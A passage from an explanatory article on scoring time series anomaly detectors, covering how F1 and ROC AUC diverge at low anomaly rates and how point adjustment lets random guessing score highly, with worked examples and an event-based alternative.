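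Hermary and colleagues map how each measure changes with recall and specificity. When 10% to 28% of cases are anomalies, all four measures behave much alike. They diverge when anomalies are rarer, and F1 and ROC AUC then agree least. With 5% anomalies, a detector that finds every anomaly needs a specificity of about 0.9 to reach an F1 of 0.5. (The paper puts it at about 0.6, but the formula gives an F1 of only 0.21 there.)

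They also warn that random predictions can get a ROC AUC of about 0.75 by luck. One would expect a deviation that large in a test with a single anomaly. With 100 independent anomalies, a lucky random detector would typically score about 0.52. The warning still matters for time series, where an anomaly can last for hundreds of readings. Each of the 250 series in the UCR collection has just one anomalous stretch, so a detector's score on one series depends on a single event, however many readings that event covers.

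### Point adjustment

Many papers on time series anomaly detection change the detector's output before calculating F1. If the detector flags any reading in an anomalous stretch, they count every reading in that stretch as found. This practice, called point adjustment, has a sensible motive, since one alarm is enough to send an engineer to check a pump.

It also gives high scores to random guessing. Take 10,000 readings, about a week at one a minute, with five faults that last 100 readings each. A detector flags 2% of readings at random. Without adjustment, it finds about 10 of the 500 anomalous readings and raises 190 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.03. But the chance that it hits a given fault at least once is

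1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.87.

With adjustment, it gets credit for about 434 anomalous readings. The false alarms are still 190, so

F1 = 2 × 434/(434 + 190 + 500) = 0.77.

A detector that marked three of the five faults in full, with no false alarms, would have an F1 of 0.75 and rank below it. Guessing scores even higher when faults are longer. If the 500 anomalous readings form one long fault, flagging 1% of readings at random almost always catches at least one of them and gives an F1 of about 0.91.

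Kim and colleagues made this criticism in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2022). They proposed adjusting a stretch only if the detector flags more than a chosen share of its readings. A lucky hit then raises the score much less, but someone still has to choose the share. An engineer who needs only one alarm per fault may also not care how much of the fault the detector flags.

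The adjusted score is misleading because it counts hits and false alarms in different units. One lucky flag can add 100 true positives, while each false flag adds only one false positive. Counting both hits and false alarms as events avoids this. The random detector catches about four of the five faults but raises about 27 false alarms a day, while the careful one catches three and raises none. An engineer can choose between them from those numbers. For the UCR series, which have only one fault each, the natural metric is the share of series in which the detector's highest score falls on the fault.
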